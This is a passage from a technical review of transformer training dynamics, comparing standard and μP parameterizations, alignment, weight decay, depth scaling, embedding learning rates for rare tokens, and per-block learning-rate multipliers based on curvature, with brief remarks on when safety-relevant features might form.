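| At width 4096 | SP, constant rate | SP, rate falls as 1/√n | SP, rate falls as 1/n | μP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate for embedding and normalization | 0.001 | 0.00025 | 0.0000625 | 0.001 |
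| Rate for hidden weights and readout | 0.001 | 0.00025 | 0.0000625 | 0.0000625 |
| Change in an embedding vector per step, compared with width 256 | same | 4 times smaller | 16 times smaller | same |
| Change in a hidden layer's output per step, compared with width 256 | 16 times larger | 4 times larger | same | same |

Under μP, the learning rates for hidden weights and the readout fall sixteenfold, while those for the embedding and normalization gains stay the same. Each group's outputs then change as much per step as they did in the small model. Under SP, the hidden layers speed up by a factor of 16 relative to the embedding, whichever rate the trainer picks. Keeping the small model's rate makes the hidden layers too fast, cutting it sixteenfold makes the embedding too slow, and a rate in between causes both problems to a lesser degree.

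The example also affects how to interpret the measures of settling described earlier. A typical starting weight in a hidden layer is 1/16 at width 256 and 1/64 at width 4096. Under μP, one step changes a typical weight by 1.6 percent of its starting value in the narrow model and 0.4 percent in the wide one, although the effect on the layer's output is the same. Someone who compared weight matrices between checkpoints would conclude that the wide model's hidden layers were learning four times more slowly.

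Larger models trained with Adam have usually been given lower learning rates. *Tensor Programs V* notes that the original GPT-3 models needed lower rates as they grew. In a family trained this way, the embeddings of the larger models move less per step than those of the smaller ones. If a feature forms at different steps in a small and a large model of such a family, part of the difference could come from these smaller embedding updates rather than from the larger model's capacity. This is an inference from the table, and testing it would require training the same sizes with and without corrected embedding rates.

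Adam's ε can also make layers learn at different speeds as width grows. Everett, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers*, calculate that under SP the initial gradients of the embedding and hidden weights shrink as 1/√n, but those of the readout don't. A fixed ε that has little effect in a narrow model can therefore slow the embedding and hidden layers of a wide model, while the readout learns at nearly full speed. Everett and colleagues recommend scaling ε by layer and also propose a version of Adam without ε.

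### Lazy training and feature learning

If hidden layers get a learning rate that is too small for their width, the network can still learn, but in a peculiar way called lazy training. The network then behaves like a linear function of its weights around their starting values w₀:

$$f(w) \approx f(w_0) + \nabla f(w_0) \cdot (w - w_0)$$

The hidden vectors barely move, but the output can change a lot because many tiny movements add up. Suppose the last hidden state has 10,000 coordinates and the readout weights have size 0.01. If every coordinate shifts by 0.01 in the direction that raises a token's score, the score rises by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. With a million coordinates and readout weights of size 0.001, each coordinate needs to shift by only 0.001 for the same effect. As the width goes to infinity, the shift in each coordinate goes to zero, and training only reweights what the random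 network computed at the start. In the feature-learning regime, by contrast, the hidden vectors change by an amount that doesn't vanish as the width grows.

A perfectly lazy model could never form a new feature for deception or harmful intent, so a linear probe on its hidden states would do about as well at step 0 as at the end of training.

Yang and Hu proved that any stable scaling rule of this family leads to exactly one of the two regimes at infinite width. Under SP with SGD, a learning rate that falls as 1/n makes the network lazy, and a larger one makes the token scores grow without limit. Adam reduces this problem, because at a rate of 1/n the hidden weights still change their outputs by a constant amount. However, the embedding stops learning at that rate, since its movement per step shrinks to zero as width grows.

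Yet *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) says that SP is still the dominant choice in practice and that networks trained with it do learn features. Haas and colleagues tried to explain why, and observed that the best single learning rate often falls only as about 1/√n, well above the level at which the theory predicts training should break down.

They attribute this to the loss function. Language models train with cross-entropy, the loss in nats used in earlier sections. Its gradient with respect to a token's score is the token's predicted probability, minus 1 if the token is the correct one, so it stays between −1 and 1 however large the scores become. With squared error, the gradient is the score minus its target, so a huge score produces a huge gradient and an even larger overshoot on the next step. Haas and colleagues proved that, for SGD with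 cross-entropy, there is a range of learning rates between 1/n and 1/√n in which the scores diverge but the activations and the loss remain stable. At 1/√n, hidden layers learn features at full strength whatever the width, but the change in the input layer's activations shrinks as 1/n.

They tested this on image classifiers up to width 16,384 and on Pythia-style language models up to width 4096, or 1.4 billion weights. In the image classifiers, the largest usable rates fell roughly as 1/n with squared error and 1/√n with cross-entropy, as predicted. For language models trained with Adam, the best rates also fell roughly as 1/√n, provided the normalization gains were trainable. When the researchers froze the gains, the best rate fell faster, closer to 1/n. They suggest that trainable gains stabilize training enough to allow a larger rate, which lets the embedding keep learning somewhat. The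 third column of the table above would then describe ordinary practice fairly well, with embeddings moving four times too little and hidden layers four times too much.

### How well the weight changes line up with their inputs

The 1/n rule depends on full alignment between a layer's weights and inputs, which Everett and colleagues were the first to measure on a large scale. They trained tens of thousands of transformers with widths from 128 to 16,384, the largest having 26.8 billion parameters. They measured how a layer's sum grows with width n, expressed as nᵃ. The exponent a is 0.5 when weights and inputs are unrelated and 1 when they are fully aligned. If width increases 16-fold, from 256 to 4,096, the sum grows by a factor of 4 when a is 0.5, 8 when a is 0.75 and 16 when a is 1.

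In models with 1.9 billion parameters trained with Adam, every layer's exponent started at 0.5, as expected for random weights. Under μP, the readout's exponent rose above 0.9 early in training but was below that for most of the run. Under SP, it peaked between 0.7 and 0.8. The exponents of the feed-forward layers never exceeded 0.8. If these values are right, hidden learning rates could fall more slowly than 1/n.

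In *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers*, Shigida, Hanin and Gromov (2026) built such a rule for a transformer variant that rescales its weights and activations to unit length throughout training. They also measured partial alignment, and made the hidden and readout rates fall as n to the power −3/4. They made the embedding rate fall as 1/√n, because the coordinates of a unit-length vector get smaller as their number grows. From width 256 to 4096, hidden rates fall eightfold and embedding rates fourfold. With these changes, the best base learning rate transferred across widths slightly better than under μP.

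Everett and colleagues compared learning rates derived by assuming full alignment with rates derived by assuming none. Assuming no alignment gave slightly lower losses for μP, but the best base rate changed with width, so it would have needed retuning at each size. Assuming full alignment kept the best base rate nearly constant in both SP and μP, even though the measured alignment was only partial.

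*Tensor Programs V* argued that μP is the only scheme of its kind that allows transfer across width. Everett and colleagues showed that SP also transfers if each layer type has its own learning rate: constant for the embedding and proportional to 1/n for the hidden weights and readout. With these rates and constants tuned on a smaller model, SP reached a loss of 2.572 at 26.8 billion parameters, compared with 2.599 for μP. Even the 15.3-billion-parameter SP model, the second largest, beat the largest μP model. In an earlier GPT-3 comparison, μP had reached a validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a rerun with the original settings. Everett and colleagues attributed that advantage to the μP model's tuned constants and separate rates by layer, since the rerun used one global rate. *Tensor Programs V* mentions two more differences between those runs, in how attention handled positions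 and in numerical precision.

SP with separate rates still has the larger starting weights in its readout. Everett and colleagues attributed its success to a lack of alignment between those weights and the changes in the hidden state. Haas and colleagues dispute this, arguing that Everett's measure mixes two quantities: the alignment of weight changes with current inputs, and the alignment of starting weights with changes in those inputs. They measured the two separately over about 2,000 batches and found that both depended little on width, as the original theory predicts. They argue that the scores do grow with width, but that cross-entropy keeps this growth from destabilizing training. They also found that the scheme's learning rates failed to transfer on image data. For language models, the practical advice is the same under both explanations, because both lead to a constant embedding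 rate.

*Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) raises a more basic objection. The derivation at the start of this section used a batch of one token, but a real step combines gradients from many tokens, 1,048,576 in the paper's experiments. If those gradients were unrelated, a token's own contribution to the step would align perfectly with its input, and the other tokens' contributions would interfere at random. Each interfering contribution would be weaker than the aligned one by a factor of √n, where n is the width, but together they would outweigh it by roughly √(B/n), where B is the batch size in tokens. At width 2048, that is a factor of about 23. Early in training, gradients are similar across tokens, so alignment is high. It drops as the gradients diversify.

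To track the consequences, Kosson and colleagues express changes as fractions of current values. With W for a layer's weights, Y for its outputs and double bars for overall length,

$$\frac{\lVert \Delta Y \rVert}{\lVert Y \rVert} = r \cdot \frac{\lVert \Delta W \rVert}{\lVert W \rVert}$$

Here r is the alignment of the latest weight change with the inputs, divided by the alignment of the whole weight matrix with the inputs. μP assumes that r grows as √n, which exactly offsets the smaller relative weight changes in wide models. In the LLaMA-type models that Kosson and colleagues trained, r depended on width at the start but quickly fell to about 1 at every width. After that, μP's smaller steps would make the hidden layers of a wide model change too slowly.

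Weight decay can correct for this. Each step of size η in an unrelated direction adds about η² to a squared weight w², and decay with constant λ removes about 2ηλw². The two balance when

$$w^2 = \frac{\eta}{2\lambda}, \qquad \frac{\eta}{w} = \sqrt{2\eta\lambda}$$

In this balance, the relative change per step depends only on the product of learning rate and decay constant. In the example where width grows from 256 to 4096, μP cuts the hidden learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0000625. If the decay constant stays at 0.1, the product falls sixteenfold and the relative change falls fourfold. Raising the decay constant to 1.6 keeps both the same. This approach, called independent weight decay, gave much better transfer in models with a billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) likewise reports that transferring rates through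 μP helps mainly early in training, and that extending the benefit requires adjusting weight decay.

With independent decay, μP acts as a kind of extra warmup for hidden weights and the readout. In one comparison, their relative changes began at a sixteenth of their size without μP and approached that size as the weights neared their balance. Kosson and colleagues got most of the same benefit without μP by adding an exponential warmup to the usual linear one. Lengthening the linear warmup did not work as well. By this account, μP slows hidden layers relative to embeddings most strongly at the start of a run, when the earliest checkpoints are saved.

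Haas's and Kosson's measurements of alignment seem to conflict because they compare different things. Haas and colleagues compared the effect of the total weight change since the start of training with the largest effect that change could have on any input. Kosson and colleagues compared the effect of the weight change in a single step with the overall length of that change. Alignment can be high by the first measure and low by the second if the changes spread over many directions. Kosson's measure more closely reflects how fast a layer is changing at a given moment.

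Their account may also explain the puzzling result from Everett and colleagues, who trained their main models without weight decay. Kosson and colleagues found that without it, weights keep growing until accumulated steps outweigh the starting values. From that point, the weights and the steps are proportional to the learning rate, so their ratio no longer depends on it. A learning rate derived from the wrong alignment would therefore do little harm late in such a run.

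### Scaling with depth

Adding layers creates a similar problem, because every layer adds its output to the residual stream. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, consider models in which layer ℓ of L performs

$$h^{\ell+1} = h^{\ell} + L^{-\alpha} F_\ell(h^{\ell})$$

where F is an attention or feed-forward block. They recommend α = 1, which divides each block's output by the depth, and call the resulting scheme CompleteP. With smaller values of α, they argue, each block of a very deep network becomes lazy: its output depends almost linearly on its own weights. For models with 1.5 billion parameters outside the embeddings, CompleteP needed 11.8 percent less computation than μP at the best ratio of width to depth, and 34.4 percent less in a model with 179 layers.

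Dey and colleagues found that learning rates transfer across depth with α = 1 but not with α = 1/2. Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues got transfer with both values in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration* (2025), and α = 1/2 did slightly better in their largest model. Under CompleteP the hidden learning rates don't depend on depth, so doubling the number of layers halves the effect of one step in any single layer on the residual stream. The direct effect of a step in the embedding stays the same. Individual layers in a deep model may therefore look slow compared with the embedding, even if together they are learning as fast as the layers of a shallow model.

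### Equal scaling and unequal timing

μP equalizes how the size of each layer's change depends on width. It doesn't say when any layer finishes learning. Its rules contain no constants, so they can keep the ratio between two groups' speeds the same at widths 256 and 4096, but they don't say what that ratio should be. Mlodozeniec and colleagues searched for it directly. They tuned learning rates and other settings separately for 13 types of module in a model with 50 million parameters. A model with the best shared settings needed 2.3 times as much training to reach the same loss. Carried over to a run with about 600 times the computation, the separate settings still sped up training by a factor of 1.32. The best rates therefore differ between groups even at a width where SP and μP coincide.

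The rules are also the same for all hidden layers. Query-key, value-output and feed-forward weights get a learning rate of 1/n at every depth. The rules therefore can't be the source of the bottom-up order that Diehl Martinez and colleagues observed in Pythia, or of any lead of feed-forward blocks over attention. Kalra and Barkeshli traced most of μP's advantage over SP to the embedding's learning rate alone, and found that the readout's smaller starting weights contribute little. Those weights lower the initial sharpness, but warmup has much the same effect.

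Wider models can learn faster than narrower ones even when their layers change by the same amount per step. *Tensor Programs V* trained four-layer μP transformers with widths from 256 to 32,768 and found that wider models matched or beat narrower ones throughout training, except for a brief stretch around 100 million tokens. Because a wider model is often further along at a given step, a feature could appear in it earlier.

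The theory is also least realistic about the length of training, which matters most for questions of timing. The derivation of μP assumes that the width grows while the number of steps stays fixed, but a real run has many more steps than the model has coordinates. According to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), the first formal proof that learning rates transfer across width covers only linear networks, which have no nonlinear functions between their layers. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) calls longer training runs a major challenge for the theory. In experiments, learning rates also fail to transfer when only the length of the run changes. Mlodozeniec and colleagues had to lower the learning rate for longer runs, and Shigida and colleagues found that the best rate fell in inverse proportion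 to the cube root of the number of tokens.

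## Why slow embeddings hold back the rest of the model

In a wide model under standard parameterization, the embedding moves less per step than it should. Kalra and Barkeshli found that the layers above don't make up for this, although in principle they could learn to work with whatever vectors the embedding's lookup table supplies. In their results, a slow embedding raises the final loss and can make the whole run unstable.

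### Sixteen mixtures of SP and μP

They trained GPT-style transformers with 12 layers and widths from 128 to 2048 on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Each run took 10,000 steps of about a million tokens, and the first 2,000 steps were warmup. Under AdamW, SP and μP differ in four settings, so there are 2⁴ = 16 ways to mix them. For each mixture and width, the researchers tried 20 peak learning rates and 8 strengths of weight decay. They then fitted a formula to the final losses:

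$$L(\nu, n) = L_\infty + A n^{-\alpha} + \tfrac{1}{2}\, C n^{\gamma} \big(\nu - \nu^*(n)\big)^2$$

Here ν is the base-2 logarithm of the learning rate, and ν*(n) is its best value at width n. The first two terms describe how the best loss falls toward a limit as models widen. The last term is the extra loss from not using the best rate, and the remaining letters are fitted constants. If the formula fits well, researchers can use small models to predict what will happen in large ones.

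SP's fitting error was about three times μP's. SP was often unstable near its best learning rate, so small changes in the rate made the final loss vary erratically. At lower rates it trained smoothly but ended with a higher loss. SP and μP were close on two other measures, the projected loss at infinite width and the increase in loss from a slightly wrong learning rate in wide models. The table shows the results of changing one setting at a time.

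| Setting | Changed to μP's value in SP | Changed to SP's value in μP |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding learning rate | Instability disappears; matches μP | Training becomes unstable |
| Normalization learning rate | Error of fit about 10 times SP's, but best projected loss | Almost no effect |
| Divisor for attention scores | Still unstable; wide models more sensitive to a wrong rate | Error of fit similar to SP's; wide models more sensitive to a wrong rate |
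| Starting weights of the readout | Almost no effect | Unstable at small widths only |

Changing the embedding's learning rate was the only adjustment that both removed the instability from SP and brought it back in μP. Matching μP means multiplying SP's embedding learning rate by the model's width, which is 2,048 in the widest model.

The attention result is odd. These models widen by adding heads of a fixed size, so the choice of divisor should matter little for transfer across widths. Some of the effect may be noise, because each run used a single random seed.

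Weight decay made SP's losses more predictable, but never as predictable as μP's. With a warmup of only 100 to 500 steps, even μP gave erratic results. When Kalra and Barkeshli trained each model on 20 tokens per weight instead of for a fixed 10,000 steps, most mixtures had nearly the same projected loss, but μP with a slow embedding still differed.

### Changing the embedding's rate during a run

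Kalra and Barkeshli also cut the embedding's learning rate to SP's level partway through μP runs, leaving everything else unchanged. An early cut slowed learning drastically. The runs later recovered most of the difference, but a loss gap of about 0.1 to 0.2 nats remained at the end, and it was larger for earlier cuts. With a gap of that size, the model typically gives the correct next token a probability 10 to 18 percent lower than it would without the cut.

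In SP runs they did the reverse, and raising the rate early removed the instabilities and lowered the final loss. The hidden layers' learning rate was the same with and without the switch, so it can't explain the instability on its own. The researchers don't have a full explanation, but they suggest that later layers can't easily make up for a poor first layer because it has no earlier layer to compensate for it. They found a similar pattern in convolutional image classifiers, where raising only the first layer's rate made SP behave much like μP.

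They conclude that the embedding's rate matters most early in training. The experiments don't quite establish this, because a run that switches early also spends more steps at the new rate. Switching at step 1,000 keeps the embedding slow for 9,000 steps, while switching at step 8,000 keeps it slow for only 2,000. Slowing the embedding for the same number of steps at different points in training, then restoring its rate, would separate the effect of timing from the effect of duration.

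In the most extreme test, they froze the embedding at its random starting values. μP runs became unstable and ended with a clearly higher loss, though the gap shrank as models widened. Part of the gap comes from having fewer weights to train. At width 128, the embedding has 6.4 million weights, while the 12 layers together have only about 2.4 million. But μP models with frozen embeddings also did worse than ordinary ones with the same number of trainable weights. Freezing had a much smaller effect on SP, and almost none at large widths. That fits the width rules, since SP's embedding barely moves in a wide model anyway.

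Kalra and Barkeshli trained all of these language models with AdamW on one dataset, and every model had the same depth and at most about a billion weights. They measured loss and stability but did not look at when any feature formed.

### Common and rare tokens in the same table

Even at a good learning rate, the rows of an embedding learn at different speeds, because a token's row gets a gradient only on steps when the token appears in the batch. *TIDE* (Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the rarest tokens get about 1,660 updates in a run of 200 billion tokens. With the small batches it assumes, the run has about 12 million steps, and the most common tokens appear in almost every one.

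Under plain gradient descent, rarity is a severe handicap. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, illustrate it with a toy problem. Each token k has one weight, w_k, whose best value is zero, and its error counts in proportion to the token's frequency π_k. After t steps of size α, the weight is

$$w_k(t) = (1 - \alpha \pi_k)^t \, w_k(0)$$

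Suppose the step size α is 1, a common token makes up a tenth of the text, and a rare token makes up a ten-thousandth. After 100 steps, the common token's weight has fallen to 0.003 percent of its starting value, while the rare token's weight is still at 99 percent. A much larger step size doesn't solve this, because when α is above 20, the common token's weight overshoots zero by more on every step. Sign descent, a simplified form of Adam, moves every weight by the same amount on each step. If that amount is 1 percent of the starting value, both weights reach zero after 100 steps.

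Kunstner and colleagues saw the same contrast in a small GPT-2 model. They divided the tokens by frequency into ten groups, each making up about a tenth of the text. SGD made little or no progress on the rarest groups, while Adam improved on all of them. The contrast persisted in smaller models when every step used the whole dataset, so random sampling of batches can't be the cause. However, they measured how well models predict rare tokens, which depends on the readout, and they mention slow embeddings for rare input tokens only as a further possibility.

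Even a rare token's readout row gets a gradient on every step, because the model gives every token some probability at every position, although *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (2026) notes that most of that gradient often comes from positions where the token is the correct answer. The token's embedding row, however, gets a gradient of exactly zero on most steps, which Adam can't scale up.

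Adam only partly compensates for a token's rarity. Suppose a token appears once every 100 steps, always with the same gradient g. At each step, Adam keeps 90 percent of its average gradient m and 95 percent of its average squared gradient v, as in Kalra and Barkeshli's runs. When the token appears, m rises to about 0.1g and v to about 0.05g², so each weight in the token's embedding row moves by 0.1/√0.05, or about 0.45, times the learning rate. Both averages then fade gradually, so the row keeps moving, with each move about 92 percent as long as the one before. Over the 100 steps, each weight moves a total of about 5.8 times the learning rate. For a common token with the same gradient at every step, the total is 100 times the learning rate.

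The rare token's row therefore moves 17 times less, even if the token is many thousands of times rarer. But all of that movement comes from one batch, which may contain the token only once. The example isn't extreme, because at Pythia's batch size the rarest tokens in Jaiswal's count would appear about once every 57 steps.

Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*, used checkpoints of Pythia-12B and OLMo-7B to track how soon the distances between words in the embedding came to resemble the final distances. Common words settled earlier, but each appearance of a less common word changed its vector more. Among the 1,000 most common words, only the top 100 lost all trace of their random starting vectors. Very common words are often grammatical ones such as "the" and "of", and they could not separate the effect of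 frequency from that of function. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) describes the embeddings of frequent tokens as the first parameters in the model to stabilize.

Weight decay probably widens the gap, because it shrinks a token's embedding row even on steps when the token is absent. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites earlier work in which decay affected rare tokens most. In a one-billion-parameter LLaMA-type model, Jaiswal and colleagues saw the rows of rare tokens keep shrinking while those of common tokens kept growing. But older studies cited in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* found longer vectors for rare tokens than for common ones. These results may differ partly because some training recipes exempt the embedding from decay and others don't.

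### Vocabulary size and the best embedding rate

μP's derivation lets the width grow but keeps the vocabulary fixed. Real vocabularies are usually much larger than the width, and Hayou and Liu (2025), in *Optimal Embedding Learning Rate in LLMs*, argue that this changes how fast the embedding should learn.

They analysed one step of sign descent in a network that has only an embedding and a readout. An embedding row affects the scores of all m tokens in the vocabulary, so the gradient for each of its n coordinates is a sum over m readout rows. The step follows the sign of that sum. When m is large, the sum has little to do with any single readout row, so the n contributions to one token's score mostly cancel. The typical change in a score is proportional to

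$$\eta\, \sigma \sqrt{\,n + \frac{2n(n-1)}{\pi m}\,}$$

where η is the embedding's learning rate, σ is the size of the readout's starting weights and π is the usual 3.14. With a tiny vocabulary, the second term dominates and the change grows as n, as μP assumes. With a width of 2048 and a vocabulary of 50,304, the two terms are 2,048 and 53, so the change grows only as about √n. Together with the starting weights that worked best in their experiments, this led Hayou and Liu to set the embedding's rate at √n times that of the other layers, where μP would use n times.

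In small models with a vocabulary of 32,768, the best learning rate for the embedding did fall as the width rose from 256 to 4096. In a model with a billion weights and a width of 2048, trained on 1.75 trillion tokens, setting the embedding's rate at √2048, or about 45, times that of the other layers gave a lower loss throughout training than using one rate for all. Raising the ratio further brought only marginal gains. This is good evidence against a single rate, but it does little to show whether the ratio should scale with √n or n, where n is the width.

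The two rules may also be similar in effect. μP keeps the size of the embedding's starting weights and its learning rate constant as the width n grows, while Hayou and Liu shrink both as 1/√n. Under both rules, one step changes the embedding by the same fraction of its starting size at every width. That fraction may be what matters, because normalization removes the embedding vector's size before the vector reaches the first block. In Kalra and Barkeshli's version of SP, the fraction falls as 1/n.

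The derivation has two weak points. It uses squared error, which spreads the initial error over the whole vocabulary. Cross-entropy concentrates the error on the tokens that come next, which could make the contributions add up again. The derivation also assumes batches so large that every token appears on every step, so token frequency drops out of the embedding formula. Hayou and Liu themselves expect the best rule to take frequency into account.

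### Simple statistics first, context later

Embeddings also pick up some kinds of structure sooner than others. In Pythia-12B, Papadimitriou and Prince found that distances between word embeddings matched human judgments of similarity about as well at step 10,000 as at the end of training. How well the embeddings matched grammatical categories peaked about 15 percent of the way through training. The embeddings kept moving after that, and the pairs that drew closest together were mostly rare technical nouns and their plurals.

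In *Context Staircase*, Yao, Hang and Xu (2026) propose a more general order. In their account, a token's embedding first reflects which tokens tend to follow it, regardless of the rest of the text. Later it also reflects how the next token depends on one other token in the context, then on two, and so on.

They derive this order from a simple network that adds up the embeddings of its input tokens and applies a nonlinear function. In the gradient for one token's embedding, each part contains one extra embedding factor for every context token it involves. If the embeddings start at a size of 0.01, the part with one context token is initially about 100 times weaker than the part with none, and the part with two is about 10,000 times weaker. The difference disappears as the embeddings grow.

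When such a network learned to add two numbers, the embeddings first lined up in numerical order, because nearby numbers lead to similar sums. Later they also separated into odd and even. Yao and colleagues then tried modular addition, in which sums wrap around like hours on a clock. Each number leads to every answer equally often in this task, so the embeddings have nothing useful to learn in the first stage. They all pointed in nearly the same direction, and the network made no progress until context began to influence them. Fixed random embeddings did better early on because they kept the numbers apart. Training the embeddings can therefore hinder the network at first, in contrast to what Kalra and Barkeshli found for language.

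The evidence from real text is more limited. Yao and colleagues trained a model with 0.7 billion weights on 36 billion tokens and examined the 200 most frequent tokens. The similarity between two tokens' embeddings soon began to track the similarity of their next-token statistics. This match peaked near the start of training and then declined to a stable level, as the theory predicts. They also tried to reconstruct the embeddings' similarities from statistics that include one context token, which worked well from early on. But those statistics contain the simpler ones, so this test can't show when context began to matter. The theory also requires starting weights smaller than 1/√n, far below the constant size that Kalra and Barkeshli used.

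Attention can hold back the embedding in turn. In one of Yao's tasks, only one token in each sequence mattered. Attention to the other tokens soon fell to almost zero, and their embeddings nearly stopped changing. Someone comparing checkpoints could mistake these embeddings for fully trained ones.

### Features about rare subjects

None of these studies measured when a safety-relevant feature forms, so any claim about timing is an inference from their results. A feature for insults or flattery can draw on common words, whose embeddings settle early, but a feature for a particular toxin depends on rare words and may not form until their embeddings carry enough information.

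Some indirect evidence supports this. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) reports that models learn rare tokens substantially later than frequent ones. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, a 2025 study by Merullo and colleagues found that OLMo and GPT-J had linear representations of factual relations only when subject and object appeared together often enough in the training data. Jaiswal and colleagues put similar words, such as ibuprofen and acetaminophen, in otherwise identical sentences and found that the two words' hidden states stayed almost the same through most layers of their billion-weight model. If that also holds for a dangerous compound and a similar harmless one, a probe on the middle layers could confuse them. Rarity can't be the only cause, though, because common pairs such as "their" and "there" showed the same effect.

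A feature for a rare subject could form late even if the embedding isn't responsible, because the other layers also get few examples of that subject. Tokenizers also break many rare words into pieces. If the pieces are common, their embedding rows train well, and any delay would come from the layers that combine them. Jaiswal and colleagues lowered the loss for tokens of every frequency by adding eight extra embedding tables that feed into every layer, but those tables also gave the model more capacity, which could explain the improvement.

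A cleaner experiment would train two copies of a model on the same data and raise the learning rate in one copy for the embedding rows of a few rare tokens. If a probe could detect the subject earlier in that copy, the embedding had been delaying the feature.

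## Differences in curvature and separate learning rates for each block type

Width and token frequency affect how far a weight moves and how much its layer's output changes. The loss also curves more sharply for some parameter groups than for others, and a learning rate that is safe for the sharp groups can be needlessly low for the flat ones. A loss with only two weights shows why:

$$L(a, b) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(100\,a^2 + b^2)$$

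The slope of the loss changes 100 times as fast along weight a as along weight b. Both weights start at 1, and the best value for each is 0. A step of plain gradient descent multiplies a by 1 − 100η and b by 1 − η, where η is the learning rate.

| Learning rate | a after 100 steps | b after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 (from the first step) | 0.37 |
| 0.019 | 0.00003 | 0.15 |
| 0.021 | about 14,000 | 0.12 |

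Above a learning rate of 0.02 (2 divided by a's curvature of 100), each step overshoots zero by more than the last, and a diverges. If both weights share one rate, this limit applies to b as well. At a rate of 0.01, b needs about 460 steps to fall to 1 percent of its starting value. With separate rates of 0.01 for a and 1 for b, both reach zero in one step.

A real network has a second derivative of the loss for every pair of weights, and the Hessian is the table of these derivatives. Sharpness usually means the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, which is the curvature along the direction in which the loss curves most. Networks tend to train close to the limit that sharpness sets on the learning rate. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) tracked a proxy for sharpness that takes little compute in OLMo 2 models with up to 7 billion parameters.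 Sharpness rose during training and then stayed near the highest level that the learning rate allowed, a state known as the edge of stability. In this state, the weights oscillate along sharp directions without diverging, while most of the improvement in loss comes from slow, steady movement along flat ones.

### The order from flattest to sharpest

The Hessian of a billion-weight model has 10¹⁸ entries, so researchers estimate parts of it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Sharpness Disparity Principle in Transformers for Accelerating Language Model Pre-Training*, estimated one number per weight from squared gradients. They ran a batch of B examples through the model, but replaced each correct next token with one drawn at random from the model's own predicted probabilities. They then computed the gradient g of the average loss. For a parameter group with N weights, the average sharpness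 is

$$S = \frac{B}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i^2$$

A vocabulary of two tokens shows why this works. If the model gives one token a probability of p, the second derivative of the loss with respect to that token's score is p(1 − p), whichever token is correct. The gradient is p − 1 if the random draw picks that token and p if it picks the other. Its average square is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which also equals p(1 − p). When p is 0.9, both equal 0.09. Averaging the gradient over B independent draws divides its expected square by B, so the formula multiplies by B to compensate. The estimate leaves out the curvature from the network's nonlinearity, so it is most accurate near a minimum of the loss.

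Wang and colleagues applied it to a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights and a LLaMA model with 237 million. From flattest to sharpest, the order was embeddings, query-key, feed-forward, value-output and normalization. These five types do not include a separate readout. The embeddings were much flatter than the other types, and the normalization gains were much sharper. The order emerged within the first 1,000 of 50,000 steps and lasted for the rest of the run.

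Warmup also ended at step 1,000. By then the models had trained on about 490 million tokens, a count Pythia reaches in 234 steps. If Pythia behaves similarly, the order could already be present at its step-256 checkpoint.

The embedding is flat partly because of rare tokens. A rare token's row usually has a gradient of zero, so its average squared gradient is tiny. Consistent with this, the embedding's sharpness varied far more from weight to weight than that of other groups. Zhang (2026), in *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers*, confirmed the link in a small transformer with a vocabulary of 256 tokens. From the start of training, the curvature of each token's embedding row depended on the token's frequency. The readout's rows had similar curvature at first, and differences developed only during training.

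The normalization gains are sharp partly because there are so few of them. In the 237-million-weight LLaMA model, a normalization layer has 1,024 gains and a feed-forward matrix has 4.2 million weights. If the two contributed equally to the total curvature, the average gain would be 4,096 times as sharp as the average feed-forward weight. Wang and colleagues derived upper bounds on sharpness that depend on the number of parameters in each group and the overall size of its weights. The bounds are consistent with the gains being the sharpest group. However, the true values may not follow the same order as their upper bounds, and the bounds don't separate query-key from value-output weights.

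Curvature averaged over individual weights can also be misleading about stability, because a group with a low average may still contain a very sharp direction. Suppose 1,000 weights affect the loss only through their sum s, and the loss is s²/2. Each weight on its own has a curvature of 1, but the curvature is 1,000 along the direction in which they all move together. If each weight instead had its own separate loss with a curvature of 1, the average would still be 1, and so would the curvature in every direction.

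Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested stability more directly by varying the learning rates of individual modules until training failed. The highest workable rates differed between modules by several orders of magnitude, which supports the idea of uneven limits. Each module's limit also depended on the other modules' rates, too irregularly for a simple formula to predict.

Sharpness had no clear pattern by depth in the eight-layer LLaMA model. This counts against a smoother loss in the early layers as the explanation for Pythia's bottom-up order, but one eight-layer model is weak evidence. When Mlodozeniec and colleagues gave each module type its own learning rate but stopped adjusting rates by depth, they kept most of the benefit of separate tuning but lost a noticeable part. So depth matters somewhat, but less than module type.

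### Multipliers for each block type

Wang and colleagues used the order to speed up training. At the end of warmup, they left the normalization gains at the best shared learning rate and multiplied that rate by 4 for value-output weights, 6 for feed-forward weights, 8 for query-key weights and 10 for embeddings. In a LLaMA model with 1.1 billion weights, the best shared rate was 0.0004, so the embeddings trained at up to 0.004. Training was 1.92 times as fast as with the shared rate.

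Adam already makes part of this correction because it divides by the square root of the average squared gradient, which is closely related to the sharpness estimate above. In the two-weight example, the ideal rates differ by a factor of 100, the full ratio of the curvatures, but the square root supplies a factor of only 10. Separate learning rates would have to supply the remaining factor of 10. This reasoning is only approximate for a real network, but it fits the researchers' experience that modest, hand-tuned multipliers worked better than multipliers strictly inversely proportional to sharpness.

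They also raised the rates step by step in the 237-million-weight model:

| Groups with a raised rate | Final loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| None | 2.834 |
| Embedding | 2.818 |
| Embedding and feed-forward | 2.791 |
| Embedding, feed-forward and all attention weights | 2.784 |
| Normalization only, doubled | 2.837 |

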